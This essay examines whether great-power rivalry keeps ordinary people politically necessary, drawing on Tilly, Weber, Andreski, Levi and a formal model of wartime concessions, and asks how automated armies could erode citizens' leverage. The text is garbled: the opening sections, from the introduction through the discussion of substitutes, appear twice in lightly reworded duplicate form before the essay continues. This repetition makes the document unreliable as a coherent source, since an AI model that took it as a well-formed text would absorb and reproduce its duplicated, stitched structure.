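# Does great-power rivalry keep ordinary people politically necessary? War, mobilization and AI

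## War, mobilization and why rulers have needed their people

A state mobilizes when it draws people, money and production into war or preparation for war. For much of modern history, the great powers could not mobilize without the cooperation of a large part of their populations. Many historians and sociologists have argued that this dependence helped produce the vote, legal rights and, later, the welfare state.

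A ruler with dangerous rivals has to match their armies. If that takes millions of people who will serve, pay taxes and work, and who might refuse or do it badly, the ruler cannot safely ignore what they want. Ordinary people are then *politically necessary*, meaning that rulers cannot get something they need without their cooperation. If artificial intelligence lets machines do the fighting and most of the producing, states could compete as fiercely as ever while their citizens no longer affected the outcome.

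### Tilly's chain from war to rights

Bellicist theory is the view that war and the threat of war built modern states and shaped their politics. Its best-known author is the American sociologist Charles Tilly, who famously wrote that "war made the state and the state made war".

In *War Making and State Making as Organized Crime* (1985), Tilly compared early European rulers to racketeers, who create a danger and then charge people for protection from it. These rulers fought to check their rivals and taxed their subjects to pay for it. None set out to found a modern state, let alone a democratic one. Tilly acknowledged that the essay had "few illustrations and no evidence worthy of the name", so it is best read as a sketch of a mechanism.

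War requires men, weapons, food, transport, and money to buy whatever a ruler cannot seize. In 1522 Francis I of France borrowed 200,000 francs from the merchants of Paris, at 12.5 percent, to fight the emperor Charles V. By the death of Louis XIV in 1715, war borrowing had pushed the crown's debt to about 3 billion francs, or some eighteen years of royal revenue. Britain paid for the Napoleonic Wars partly by raising taxes from 15 to 24 percent of national income. According to Tilly's *The Emergence of Citizenship in France and Elsewhere* (1995), armies and navies grew so much after about 1750 that mercenaries lost their appeal, and rulers turned to their own populations for troops and for new taxes to pay them.

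People resisted extraction on this scale by hiding from recruiters, dodging taxes, fighting the seizure of goods and sometimes rebelling. Rulers often responded with force, but no monarch of the period could govern anything larger than a small city-state with troops alone, or pay for enough officials to reach every household. So rulers mixed repression with persuasion and deals. A *concession* is something a ruler gives in return for cooperation, such as pay, tax changes, legal rights or the vote. *Leverage* is the ability to win concessions by withholding cooperation that someone needs. Political scientists have since modeled this bargain formally.

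The tax offices, courts and representative assemblies that came out of this bargaining outlasted the wars that had made them necessary and constrained later rulers. Officials who had once dealt with the population through nobles, guilds and tax farmers now dealt with it directly. Tilly argued that these direct dealings produced citizenship, which he defined as a continuing series of transactions in which the state and its members hold enforceable claims on each other. Armies that had lived by plunder came to depend on civilian bureaucracies and on money voted by legislatures, so they lost political power even as they grew, which few rulers can have planned.

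France in 1792 and 1793 shows how rough the process was. By the spring of 1793 the revolutionary republic was fighting Austria, Prussia, Britain, Spain, Holland and Sardinia. Constitutional changes the previous autumn had extended the vote to male wage-earners without property, though not to servants, vagabonds or criminals. The revolutionaries justified this largely by military service, arguing that a man whom the government could send to his death should have a say in choosing it. When the government called for a great levy of troops in March, parts of the country refused, and the west rose in the revolt of the Vendée. In Seysses, a village near Toulouse, an armed crowd gathered the day before recruits were to be chosen. It shouted for the death of the "patriots", the supporters of the revolution, whom it blamed for putting citizens at risk of being killed. The regional council ordered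 at least two hundred National Guards to search the village for weapons and make arrests, and charged the cost to the residents. Resistance went on for years. Between 1798 and 1805 almost every *département* south of a line from La Rochelle to Lyon listed 30 percent or more of its conscripts as missing.

People in Seysses did not trade military service for the vote. Politicians who connected voting with soldiering had granted it before the refusals, which the state met with troops. The case is weak evidence for a clean exchange of rights for recruits, and it better fits Tilly's actual claim that citizenship accumulated through long, continual negotiation. During the nineteenth century the French gained rights to assemble, associate, strike and campaign in elections, while the state required them to attend school, serve in the army and pay individually assessed taxes. Pensions, unemployment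 insurance and family allowances followed in the twentieth century.

Citizenship did not guarantee democracy either. Tilly scored states from 0 to 1 on four scales: how broad citizenship is, how equal it is, how far citizens have a binding say in government, and how well the law protects them from arbitrary treatment. A state can score high on breadth and equality but close to zero on the other two, which Tilly called a populist dictatorship. Mussolini and Hitler both emphasized the bonds of citizenship. The four qualities also had different causes. Broad citizenship depended on heavy domestic taxation, broad class coalitions and the recruitment of large forces at home. A binding say also depended on domestic taxation, as well as on representation in setting taxes and civilian control of the army. Tilly contrasted domestic taxation with revenue that a state draws directly from exports.

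### Why "more war, more state" is a misreading

Readers often reduce Tilly's argument to a law that more war makes a stronger state. A 2013 post on the international-relations blog Duck of Minerva argues that this is a plausible reading of his early work but a poor one of his later book, *Coercion, Capital, and European States*. In that book, Tilly asked why Europe had so many different kinds of state for centuries and why they eventually converged on one.

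How rulers raised the resources for war depended on the kind of region they ruled. Where there were few cities and the economy consisted mainly of landlords and peasants, rulers squeezed resources out of the countryside with the help of those who already commanded armed force there. Hungary, with its great noble estates, is an example. Where there were many cities and much trade, rulers had to bargain with merchants and bankers, who could refuse to lend. Holland is the standard example. States with a large rural population, capitalists and a fairly commercial economy could maintain standing armies, and they eventually determined the kind of war other states had to fight.

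War could weaken a central government as well as strengthen it, depending on the country's classes, technology and neighbours, so examples of war wrecking a state do not by themselves refute Tilly. Rulers made concessions to whoever had what they needed, which in Holland meant first of all the urban rich. Ordinary people gained a comparable position only when rulers needed them.

The account has weaknesses even when read correctly. The Duck of Minerva post cites the political scientist Deborah Boucoyannis, who doubts that European rulers became much better at extracting revenue in the sixteenth and seventeenth centuries and traces some of the differences between states to institutions that predate the wars. A reply on the same blog contends that Tilly overrated the coercive power of early modern sovereigns, and that turning a thesis about one continent in one period into a universal axiom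 did a good deal of damage. That warning also applies to anyone extending the thesis to an age of AI.

### Who holds the weapons

Tilly's citizens have leverage because they can refuse to supply something. An older line of thought starts from who is able to use violence.

The German historian Otto Hintze argued in the early twentieth century that the form of a country's armed forces shaped its constitution. Continental monarchs, exposed to invasion by land, kept standing armies, which they could also use against their own subjects. England, protected by the sea, relied far more on its navy, which was of little use for suppressing revolts on land. On this view, that difference helped Parliament survive.

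Max Weber, lecturing in Munich shortly before his death in 1920, argued that commoners gained political rights mainly because of military discipline. A mounted noble could fight as an individual, but the heavy infantry of the Greek cities and the guild militias of medieval towns won by holding formation, which took large numbers of trained commoners. A city that depended on such men had to arm them, and once armed they gained political rights. Weber added that the effect of discipline depended on whether soldiers brought their own equipment. Where a lord owned the weapons and fed the army, as in the ancient empires of Egypt and Mesopotamia, discipline strengthened the lord.

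The sociologist Stanislav Andreski tried to turn these observations into a general theory in *Military Organization and Society* (1954). In a passage quoted in Liberty and Power's *Stanislav Andreski* (2005), he wrote that military organization affects society mainly through "the distribution of naked power". His most lasting idea is the *participation ratio*, the share of a population serving in the armed forces. He argued that the gap between the top and the bottom of society tends to narrow when rulers need a large share of the population under arms, and to widen when a small professional force is enough. The ratio can be measured, and Our World in Data's *Military personnel as a share of total population* (2024) gives yearly figures from 1816 to 2016, though these leave out the munitions workers and taxpayers who support the people in uniform.

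Andreski thought that numbers mattered, but so did how easily armed people could suppress unarmed ones. In 1954 he thought such suppression was getting easier. He judged that even if a liberal country such as the United States won mastery of the world, it would probably not stay liberal.

### Three separate claims

Discussions of war and the state often conflate three claims, each of which can be true where the others are false: that war builds strong states, that war makes rulers need people, and that being needed gives people power.

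The claim that war builds strong states concerns tax offices and bureaucracies, and it has its own statistical literature. A state can grow very strong without its people gaining anything. Brandenburg-Prussia, for example, tried to match the armies of larger neighbours despite its small population, and in doing so built an immense bureaucracy that militarized much of German social life. The other two claims are the ones that matter for the political future of ordinary people.

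War makes rulers need their people only while they have no substitute for them. A *substitute* is anything that gives a ruler the same military result without the citizens' cooperation, such as mercenaries, foreign loans or perhaps machines. Tilly saw a modern example in the states that emerged from decolonization. Many got their weapons and military expertise from outside powers in return for commodities or an alliance, so they never had to make the bargains with their own subjects that had constrained European rulers. Their armies came to overshadow every other organization in the country. I think this is the most instructive passage in Tilly's 1985 essay for thinking about AI, because it describes military power growing without a growing need for popular cooperation.

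## War, mobilization and why rulers have needed their people

A state mobilizes when it draws people, money and production into war or preparation for war. For much of modern history, the great powers could not mobilize unless a large part of their populations cooperated. Many historians and sociologists have argued that this dependence helped ordinary people gain the vote, legal rights and, later, the welfare state.

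A ruler with dangerous rivals has to match their armies. If that takes millions of people who will serve, pay taxes and work, and who might refuse or do it badly, the ruler cannot safely ignore what they want. Ordinary people are then *politically necessary*, meaning that rulers cannot get something they need without their cooperation. If artificial intelligence leads to machines doing the fighting and most of the producing, states could compete as fiercely as ever without their citizens mattering to the outcome.

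### Tilly's chain from war to rights

Bellicist theory is the view that war and the threat of war built modern states and shaped their politics. Its best-known author is the American sociologist Charles Tilly, who wrote its most famous line, "war made the state and the state made war".

In *War Making and State Making as Organized Crime* (1985), Tilly compared early European rulers to racketeers, who create a danger and then charge people for protection from it. These rulers fought to check their rivals and taxed their subjects to pay for their wars. None set out to found a modern state, let alone a democratic one. Tilly admitted that the essay came with "few illustrations and no evidence worthy of the name", so its value lies in the mechanism it sketches.

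Rulers at war need men, weapons, food, transport, and money to buy whatever they cannot seize. In 1522 Francis I of France borrowed 200,000 francs from the merchants of Paris, at 12.5 percent, to fight the emperor Charles V. By the time Louis XIV died in 1715, war borrowing had pushed France's national debt to about 3 billion francs, or some eighteen years of royal revenue. Britain's taxes rose from 15 to 24 percent of national income during the Napoleonic Wars. According to Tilly's *The Emergence of Citizenship in France and Elsewhere* (1995), armies and navies grew so much after about 1750 that mercenaries lost their appeal, and rulers turned to their own populations for troops and for new taxes to pay them.

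People resisted extraction on this scale by hiding from recruiters, dodging taxes, fighting the seizure of goods and occasionally rebelling. Rulers often answered with force, but no monarch of the period could govern anything larger than a small city-state with troops alone, or pay for enough officials to reach every household. So they mixed repression with persuasion and deals. A *concession* is what a ruler gives in return for cooperation, such as pay, tax changes, legal rights or the vote. *Leverage* is the ability to win concessions by withholding cooperation that someone needs. Political scientists have since modeled this bargain formally.

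The bargaining left behind tax offices, courts and representative assemblies, which outlasted the wars and constrained later rulers. Officials who had once dealt with the population through nobles, guilds and tax farmers now dealt with it directly. Tilly argued that these dealings produced citizenship, a continuing series of transactions in which the state and its members hold enforceable claims on each other. Armies that had lived by plunder also came to depend on civilian bureaucracies and on money from legislatures, and so lost political power even as they grew, a side effect that few rulers can have planned.

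France in 1792 and 1793 shows how rough the process was. By the spring of 1793 the republic was fighting Austria, Prussia, Britain, Spain, Holland and Sardinia. The constitution of the previous autumn had extended the vote to male wage-earners without property, though not to servants, vagabonds or criminals. The revolutionaries justified this largely by military service, arguing that a man whom the government could send to his death should have a say in choosing that government. Then, in March, the government called for a great levy of troops. Parts of the country refused, and the west rose in the revolt of the Vendée. In Seysses, a village near Toulouse, an armed crowd gathered the day before recruits were to be chosen and shouted for the death of the "patriots", as supporters of the revolution were called. The regional council ordered at least two hundred National Guards to search the village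 for weapons and make arrests, and made the residents pay for the operation. Resistance went on for years, and between 1798 and 1805 almost every *département* south of a line from La Rochelle to Lyon listed 30 percent or more of its conscripts as missing.

The people of Seysses got the vote before the refusals began, from politicians who connected it with soldiering, so they did not trade service for suffrage. The state met the refusals with troops. The case is therefore weak evidence for a simple exchange of rights for recruits. It fits better with Tilly's claim that citizenship accumulated through continual negotiation over a long time. During the nineteenth century the French gained rights to assemble, associate, strike and campaign in elections, while the state imposed duties to attend school, serve in the army and pay individually assessed taxes. Pensions, unemployment insurance and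 family allowances followed in the twentieth century.

Citizenship did not guarantee democracy either. Tilly scored states from 0 to 1 on four scales: how broad citizenship is, how equal it is, how far citizens have a binding say in government, and how well they are protected from arbitrary treatment by the state. A state can score high on breadth and equality but close to zero on the other two, which Tilly called a populist dictatorship. Mussolini and Hitler both emphasized the bonds of citizenship. The four qualities also had different sources. Broad citizenship depended on heavy domestic taxation, broad class coalitions and the recruitment of large forces at home. A binding say depended on domestic taxation too, along with representation in setting taxes and civilian control of the army. Tilly contrasted such taxation with revenue that a state draws directly from exports.

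### Why "more war, more state" is a misreading

In his later book *Coercion, Capital, and European States*, Tilly asked why Europe had for centuries contained so many different kinds of state, and why they eventually converged on one. Readers often reduce his argument to a law that more war produces stronger states. A 2013 post on the international-relations blog Duck of Minerva argues that this is a plausible reading of his early work but a poor one of the later book.

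How rulers raised the means for war depended on the resources around them. In regions rich in coercion, with few cities and an economy of landlords and peasants, rulers squeezed resources out of the countryside and worked through the people who already commanded force there, as in Hungary with its great noble estates. In regions rich in capital, with many cities and much trade, rulers had to bargain with merchants and bankers who could refuse to lend. Holland is the standard example. States that combined a large rural population with capitalists and a fairly commercial economy could maintain standing armies, and they eventually determined how other states had to fight.

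On this account, war could weaken a central government as well as strengthen it, depending on the country's social classes, technology and neighbours, so examples of war wrecking a state do not by themselves refute Tilly. The account also suggests that concessions went to whoever had what the ruler lacked. In Holland that was first of all the urban rich, and ordinary people could hope for a comparable position only once rulers needed them.

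The theory has weaknesses even when people read it correctly. The Duck of Minerva post cites work by the political scientist Deborah Boucoyannis, who doubts that European rulers became much better at extracting revenue in the sixteenth and seventeenth centuries and thinks older institutions may explain some of what Tilly attributed to capital. According to a reply on Duck of Minerva, Tilly overrated the coercive power of early modern sovereigns, and turning a thesis about one continent in one period into a universal axiom did a good deal of damage. That warning applies with some force to extending the thesis to an age of AI.

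### Who holds the weapons

Tilly's citizens have leverage because they can refuse to supply something. An older line of thought starts from who is able to use violence.

The German historian Otto Hintze argued in the early twentieth century that the form of a country's armed forces shaped its constitution. Continental monarchs, exposed to invasion by land, kept standing armies, which they could also use against their own subjects. England, protected by the sea, relied far more on its navy, which was of little use for suppressing people on land. On this view, England's reliance on its navy helped Parliament survive.

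Max Weber, lecturing in Munich shortly before his death in 1920, traced commoners' political rights to military discipline. Mounted nobles could fight individually, but the heavy infantry of the Greek cities and the guild militias of medieval towns won by holding formation, which took large numbers of trained commoners. Cities that depended on these men had to arm them, and the armed commoners then gained political rights. Weber also thought it mattered greatly whether soldiers brought their own equipment or a lord supplied it. Where the ruler owned the weapons and fed the army, as in ancient Egypt, soldiers had no such leverage.

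The sociologist Stanislav Andreski tried to build a general theory from such observations in *Military Organization and Society* (1954). He wrote that military organization affects society mainly through "the distribution of naked power", in a passage quoted in Liberty and Power's *Stanislav Andreski* (2005). His most lasting idea is the *participation ratio*, the share of a population serving in the armed forces. He argued that the gap between the top and bottom of society tends to narrow when rulers need a large share of the population under arms, and to widen when a small professional force is enough. The ratio can be measured, and Our World in Data's *Military personnel as a share of total population* (2024) gives figures for 1816 to 2016. These figures leave out the munitions workers and taxpayers who support the armed forces.

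Andreski thought that outcomes depended not only on numbers but also on how easily armed people could suppress unarmed ones, and in 1954 he thought this was getting easier. He judged that if a liberal country such as the United States won mastery of the world, it would probably not stay liberal.

### Three separate claims

Discussions of war and the state often conflate three claims: that war builds strong states, that war makes rulers need people, and that being needed gives people power. Any of these can be true in a place where the others are false.

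Whether war builds strong states, with effective tax offices and bureaucracies, is a separate question from whether ordinary people gain politically, and it has its own statistical literature. A state can grow very strong without its people gaining much. Brandenburg-Prussia, for example, tried to match the armies of larger neighbours from a small population, and in doing so built an immense administrative machine that militarized much of German social life. The political future of ordinary people depends on whether rulers need them and whether they can use that need to their advantage.

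War makes rulers need their people only when they have no *substitute*, meaning a way to get the same military result without the citizens' cooperation. Mercenaries and foreign loans are substitutes, and machines may be one too. Tilly saw a modern example in the states that emerged from decolonization. Many got their weapons and military expertise from outside powers in return for commodities or an alliance, so they largely escaped the bargains with their own subjects that had constrained European rulers. Their armies came to overshadow every other organization in the country. This part of the 1985 essay bears most directly on AI, because it describes military power growing without a growing need for popular cooperation.

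The claim that being needed gives people power is the most fragile. A ruler who needs people may find it cheaper to compel them than to pay them. Brian Downing, in *The Military Revolution and Political Change* (1992), argued that late medieval Europe already had a basis for liberal democracy in its representative assemblies, and that severe military danger tended to destroy it, above all in countries that had to meet the danger from their own resources. On that reading, heavy demands on a population tended to reduce its liberties, which is nearly the reverse of Tilly's chain. The two may partly be describing different periods, since Downing's assemblies represented nobles and towns and Tilly's account of mass citizenship starts in earnest with the French Revolution, but that does not fully resolve the conflict.

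Yagil Levy, a scholar at the Open University of Israel, notes that bellicist writers describe an exchange of sacrifice in war for rewards but say little about why some groups get so much more than others. He calls the missing factor *convertibility*, a group's ability to turn the power it gains from military service into rewards in civilian life, above all access to rights. The participation ratio is one of five variables that he expects to affect convertibility, so soldiers whom a state badly needs can still receive very little when they come home.

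### What rivals have demanded, and what AI might change

Rivalry between states has led rulers to demand four things of their populations: soldiers, money, war production and consent. Soldiers can desert or fail to report, and people can evade taxes or refuse to lend. The workers who produce an army's weapons, ammunition and food can strike or slow down. Consent is the public's willingness to put up with the deaths and costs of a war and with the government that is fighting it.

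In practice, rulers make the four demands together. Around Toulouse in 1793, people objected to the levy of men and to the taxes that paid for it, and many of them rejected the regime behind both. But a new technology need not affect all four demands equally. Replacing an infantryman with a drone does not by itself change who pays for the drone, who builds it, or whether the public will tolerate the war. Each demand has to be assessed separately, because rulers may stop needing their people for one and still need them for another.

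One of two opposed views is that states that use AI to compete with each other will still need people to hold ground, to pay for and build the machines, and to accept the hardships of war. On this view, a government that neglects its population will be weaker than a rival that does not, so competition will go on protecting ordinary people much as it has before.

On the other view, a state will be able to win with capital, automated production and *compute*, the chips and data centers that train and run AI systems. Rivalry then speeds up the replacement of people, because any government that keeps relying on them or paying for their cooperation falls behind one that has stopped.

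## How a ruler's need for soldiers turns into concessions

Tilly described rulers who bargained with their subjects because they needed them. But a ruler needs soldiers most during a war, and much of what he can offer them comes only afterwards, when he has less reason to keep his word. Soldiers who foresee this will put less trust in his promises, and may fight half-heartedly or not at all.

Ticchi and Vindigni (2008), in *War and Endogenous Democracy*, built a mathematical model to explain why a rich elite would give the vote to people who will use it to tax the rich, and why so many extensions of the vote came during or just after major wars.

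### The elite, the soldiers and the enemy

The model has two classes. The elite makes up a share n of the population, less than half, and each member earns R per period. Everyone else is a citizen and earns a smaller amount, P. The government taxes all incomes at a rate t and pays the revenue out in equal shares. Average income is y = nR + (1 − n)P, so each person receives t × y. A citizen therefore gains t(y − P), and a member of the elite loses t(R − y). If the elite chose the rate, it would choose zero. Citizens with the vote would choose T, the highest rate the economy can bear, so democracy in this model means only that the tax rate is T.

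The country faces an enemy. An unstable peace follows each war the country wins, and a new war breaks out in the next period with probability q. If no war breaks out, the peace becomes stable and the probability of war falls to r. All citizens serve in wartime, but the elite does not. The country wins if enough citizens make a real effort. Otherwise it loses, the enemy takes over permanently, and rich and poor alike lose a share s of their income in every later period.

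Fighting hard costs a citizen c, which stands for danger, exhaustion and everything else a soldier would rather avoid. Ticchi and Vindigni count civilian war work here too, such as that of women who replace conscripts in factories. Officers cannot watch everyone, so they catch a shirker only with probability d, and anyone they catch loses all later transfers. Fear of defeat does not solve the problem, because no single soldier decides the war. Citizens make the effort only if

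β × d × (V − V₀) ≥ c

V is the value of the future to a citizen in good standing, V₀ is its value to one whom officers have caught shirking, and β, a number between 0 and 1, discounts the future. Under this condition, a ruler has to offer soldiers more when supervision is poor. If officers catch one shirker in four, the future benefits at stake have to be worth more than four times the burden of the effort.

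In this model, payments made during the war do not motivate soldiers to fight well, because soldiers receive them regardless of how they fight. The reward has to come after the war, so soldiers have to believe they will receive it.

### Why soldiers may trust a vote more than money

An elite at war can concede nothing and lose, promise the vote, or keep power and promise transfers. In simplified notation, these choices are worth the following to each of its members:

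- concede nothing: R + β(1 − s)R / (1 − β)
- promise the vote: R + β[(1 − T)R + Ty] / (1 − β)
- promise transfers: R + βW

Each expression starts with R because the elite keeps its full income while the war lasts. Dividing by 1 − β adds up income that continues forever. W is what the elite's future is worth if it pays the smallest transfers that keep the soldiers willing. The top two lines show that the vote is better for the elite than defeat when sR is larger than T(R − y), that is, when the enemy would take more from the rich than the voters would.

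Transfers suit the elite better still, since it pays only what it must and stays in power. But it can stop paying. If it does, citizens no longer expect any reward for their efforts, so nobody fights in the next war and the country falls. That punishment is severe, but it comes only with the next war, which may be far off.

A little algebra on Ticchi and Vindigni's equations makes the point precisely. Let m be the discounted likelihood of another war as it looks from a settled peace, and k the same thing just after a war:

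m = βr / (1 − β(1 − r))

k = β[q + (1 − q)m]

Just after a war, the elite would rather go on paying a constant tax t than cheat if

t(R − y) ≤ β × k × s × R

The left side is the yearly cost of keeping the promise, and the right side is the expected loss from breaking it. In a settled peace the same test applies, but with a smaller number, m, in place of k. With invented values of 0.95 for β, 0.5 for q and 0.02 for r, k is about 0.61 and m is about 0.28. At these values, the elite would accept a tax bill just after a war more than twice as large as the one it would accept once the danger had faded.

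The elite has to keep a promise of transfers even after the country becomes safe, but it has to keep a promise of the vote only while the country is under threat, because Ticchi and Vindigni assume that it cannot take the vote back. Citizens who can vote set the taxes themselves, however safe the country becomes. Daron Acemoglu and James Robinson had already used a similar idea to explain why elites extend the vote under threat of revolution. Vesperoni and Wärneryd (2016) point out in *Democracy and International Conflict* that Acemoglu and Robinson's argument depends on treating the vote as irreversible and ordinary transfers as easy to withdraw.

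If the risk of war were the same in every year of peace, k and m would be equal and the vote would add nothing, since an elite willing to hand over power would be just as willing to pay the maximum transfers forever. Even when the danger fades, the elite can sometimes motivate soldiers with money alone, by promising a lower transfer in quiet times that it would still be willing to pay. This works if the effort is a small burden on the soldiers. The elite needs to offer the vote only when that burden, c, is so high that the lower transfer fails to motivate them.

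### How much danger brings which concession

Suppose c is that high. What the elite then does depends on s, the share of income that defeat would cost.

When s is small, the elite makes no concessions and accepts that it will lose the next war, because soldiers would cost it more than defeat. At intermediate levels, the elite wants to win, but citizens would not believe a promise of transfers, so it promises them the vote and grants it when the war ends. The lower boundary of this range is s = T(R − y) / (βkR), where the elite is just willing to keep this promise. When s is very large, the elite has so much to lose that citizens trust it to keep paying transfers even in peacetime, so it can buy their effort that way and keep political power.

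So the greatest danger does not produce the most democracy. An elite that never feels safe can make believable promises without giving up control, so its citizens get welfare but no vote. Ticchi and Vindigni see Prussia as an example of this and Britain as an example of intermediate danger. But they infer the danger largely from geography and leave a quantitative test to later work, so the match between their theory and the history is loose.

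The premise that political rights make soldiers fight harder has better support. Dan Reiter and Allan Stam found that soldiers of democracies showed more leadership and initiative on the battlefield, even after allowing for economic development. This is consistent with citizens fighting harder for a state that answers to them, though it does not show that elites granted the vote to gain that effort.

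Ticchi and Vindigni's model covers only mass armies. This lets them answer Downing's claim that early modern wars destroyed representative assemblies by pointing out that professional soldiers fought those wars, so rulers had no need to court the wider population. Because every citizen in the model serves and all of them are alike, either everyone fights or nobody does, and the exact number needed for victory makes no difference. The model therefore does not cover a ruler who needs only one citizen in a hundred and could pay that one and ignore the rest.

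### A worked example, and what an automated army does to it

The numbers in this example are illustrative, not Ticchi and Vindigni's calibration. Suppose buying the soldiers' effort with transfers costs the elite 6 and granting the vote costs it 8, in the same units as the losses from defeat, and the chance of a new war is 0.3. An elite that stops paying saves 6 but risks losing the next war, so citizens believe the promise of transfers only if 0.3 times the loss from defeat exceeds 6, which requires a loss above 20.

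If defeat would cost the elite 4, it offers nothing, because transfers would cost 6 and the vote 8. If defeat would cost 10, the elite would rather pay 6 in transfers than lose, but 0.3 times 10 is only 3, which is less than 6, so the soldiers do not believe the offer. The elite grants the vote instead, because it cannot take the vote back and 8 is still less than 10. If defeat would cost 30, 0.3 times 30 is 9, which is more than 6, so the soldiers believe the offer of transfers. The elite pays them and keeps power, which costs it 2 less than granting the vote.

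When the loss from defeat falls in a middle range, the elite loses a war that it would have been better off paying to win. If the elite would lose 7 from defeat, it would be willing to pay soldiers 6 for victory, but they would not believe the promise. It would lose even more by giving them the vote, so it does not offer that either.

The example lets the elite grant the vote immediately, whereas Ticchi and Vindigni rule out constitutional change in wartime, so their elite must still want to keep its promise after the war. To account for this, suppose the chance of a new war is 0.9 immediately after the last one and 0.3 later. With a loss of 10, breaking the promise of the vote would save the elite 8 but bring an expected loss of 9, so the elite grants the vote. The promise of transfers still fails, because the elite would also have to keep it in the later period, when a new war is less likely.

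Now suppose the elite can buy an automated force that wins the war without any citizens for 5, less than the cost of either concession. An elite that would lose only 4 from defeat would still rather lose the war, but one that would lose 10 or 30 buys the force and gives citizens nothing.

At a price of 12, the machines cost more than transfers or the vote, so the elite doesn't buy them. But their availability still limits what citizens can demand. If the elite would lose 30 from defeat and only citizens can prevent it, well-organized citizens could in principle hold out for almost 30. Once the elite can buy a machine army for 12, no demand above 12 can succeed. Citizens can extract at most the loss from defeat or the price of the best substitute, whichever is smaller.

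Even unused, the machines also make the elite's promises less believable. Without them, soldiers could believe an offer of transfers because the elite risked losing 30 if it cheated. With machines available, it risks only 12, and 0.3 times 12 is 3.6, which is less than 6. The soldiers no longer believe the offer, so the elite has to grant the vote instead.

| Loss from defeat | No machines | Machines at 12 | Machines at 5 |
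|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | nothing | nothing | nothing |
| 10 | vote | vote | elite buys machines |
| 30 | transfers | vote | elite buys machines |

The middle column shows that a substitute for soldiers can change politics long before anyone deploys it. It is weak evidence that expensive robots will spread democracy, because that result comes from giving the elite only two kinds of concession to choose from. If the price falls further, to below about 9, the elite no longer has enough reason to deliver the vote either, and it buys the machines.

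The example probably understates the effect of machines in two ways. It prices them per war, but a force that lasts for several wars would free the elite from needing citizens to fight in any of them. It also assumes that citizens demand only the minimum that gets them to fight, so the cap matters little until the price comes close to that minimum. In countries where citizens bargain through strong unions or parties and have won much more than the minimum, a substitute could reduce what they get much earlier.

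The example also concerns an elite that still holds power. Citizens who already have the vote could buy the machines themselves and avoid the fighting, which would clearly benefit them. The danger then is in assuming that nobody can take the vote back. Vesperoni and Wärneryd note that Italy, Germany and Japan were among the countries that extended the vote after the First World War and then became autocracies.

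Vesperoni and Wärneryd explain why elites extend the vote without giving soldiers any role. In their model, a flat income tax pays for defense, and everyone benefits equally from the territory the country controls. Poorer voters pay less of the bill and therefore want a larger army than the rich do. By extending the vote, an elite commits the country to high military spending, and a rival that expects this may cut its own. With two countries, only the elite of the already stronger one gains from extending the vote, and the elite of the weaker one would do better to restrict it. If this is why elites share power, automated armies need not threaten the vote, since someone still has to approve the budget. But the supporting evidence is thin. Vesperoni and Wärneryd observe that NATO's democracies account for about 60 percent of world military spending, which could reflect how rich those countries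 are.

### Levi's contingent consent

In Ticchi and Vindigni's model, soldiers care about what they will receive, not whether the rich are serving too or whether the government kept its last promise. The American political scientist Margaret Levi focuses on these questions in *Consent, Dissent, and Patriotism* (1997), a study of how democratic governments obtain soldiers. A calculating individual has little reason to risk death for a victory that everyone will share, yet more people volunteer than coercion can explain. Levi argues that their consent is contingent, and that people are more likely to give it when they think the government is treating them fairly and other citizens are doing their part.

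Levi (2019), in *Trustworthy Government and Legitimating Beliefs*, distinguishes two kinds of cooperation. People give *contingent consent* when they volunteer because they judge the government trustworthy. They show *quasi-voluntary compliance* when they obey a legal demand, such as a tax, partly because they have confidence in the government and feel an obligation to it. A trustworthy government keeps its promises, makes and applies its decisions fairly by the standards of the time, and shows that it can and will punish free-riders, who enjoy a benefit without contributing to it.

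Levi also distinguishes a trustworthy government from a legitimate one, whose authority and policies rest on widely accepted principles. People who think a government is neither trustworthy nor legitimate comply only under coercion. People who trust it comply if they believe it will make free-riders comply too. Those who find it both trustworthy and legitimate comply without coercion or assurance that others will comply. Levi concedes that it would be extremely hard to vary these beliefs experimentally and watch what people do.

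Canada in the two world wars is Levi's clearest example. English-speaking Canadians volunteered in high numbers, but French speakers did so "almost not at all", according to Levi (2022) in *Trustworthy Government*. The federal government had failed to keep its promises of bilingual education, and French speakers expected to receive orders in English, which some of them did not understand. They also believed that the constitution allowed the government to consider conscription only if an enemy invaded Canada. Levi's account can explain why the two groups behaved so differently under the same government and against the same enemy, which a model with identical citizens cannot do.

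Fairness matters for taxes too. In an interview in the Berggruen Institute's *Reports of U.S. Democracy's Death Have Been Greatly Exaggerated*, Levi describes how Australian court rulings in the 1960s and 1970s opened loopholes for well-off taxpayers. Everyone else then revolted against paying, and the government had to rebuild the system so that the rich paid their share. A ruler who depends on such cooperation therefore cannot win it with benefits alone, and may also have to make demands on powerful people he would rather leave alone.

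Konstantinidis (2011) sets out the position of Levi's critics, that a state must first have the power to coerce, and that this power, more than democratic consent, lets it take men and money from its people. The two positions are partly compatible, since Levi also thinks that people cooperate more readily with a government that can punish free-riders. They differ on what happens under a strong government that most people consider unfair. Levi would expect people to serve it grudgingly and the government to need heavy enforcement.

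### When need becomes leverage, and how rulers escape it

Taken together, the model and Levi's cases suggest four conditions under which being needed gives people leverage.

For ordinary people to win concessions, a ruler has to need them, meaning that defeat would hurt him and he cannot avoid it without a large number of them. Their work also has to be hard to compel. Guards can march a conscript to the front, but making him hold a position or tend a machine carefully takes much closer supervision. People must also be able to act together, since one man's refusal does not change the outcome of a war. French-speaking Canadians learned what their neighbors thought from newspapers and sermons, and Levi uses both as evidence of shared opinion. Finally, the ruler must have no cheap substitute for these people, for the reasons given in the worked example.

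The conditions are matters of degree, and technology can affect any of them. For example, better supervision raises d, the chance of catching a shirker. Doubling d halves the future benefit a ruler must offer, even if he needs as many soldiers as before.

Rivalry makes states want more soldiers, but they usually conscript them instead of bargaining for them. Of the 286 wartime armies with recruiting data in *Domestic Institutions and Wartime Casualties* (2011), only 52, or 18 percent, were volunteer armies. In *Determinants of Military Conscription*, Asal, Conrad and Toronto (2016) found that states in an interstate war or rivalry are more likely to conscript, and democracies less likely.

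Ticchi and Vindigni leave this option out. The only punishment in their model is the loss of future transfers, whereas real armies imprison deserters and sometimes shoot them. If a shirker whom officers catch also suffers a penalty F, the condition for effort becomes

d × [β(V − V₀) + F] ≥ c

and a ruler who can make F as large as c/d does not have to offer anything. Harsh penalties have limits in practice. They do little when the state cannot find the people who are hiding from it, as in southern France after the Revolution. A ruler also needs loyal men to carry them out. Where he has such men and can find the rest, heavy military demands may bring a population no concessions at all.

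A gentler way for a ruler to avoid concessions is to pay individuals to enlist. He bargains with each recruit separately and hires those who will accept the least. He owes nothing further to the people who stay at home. Russia's paid recruitment for its war in Ukraine is a current example. But soldiers' pay requires revenue, so the ruler may have to bargain with taxpayers instead, unless the money comes from somewhere else, such as foreign loans.

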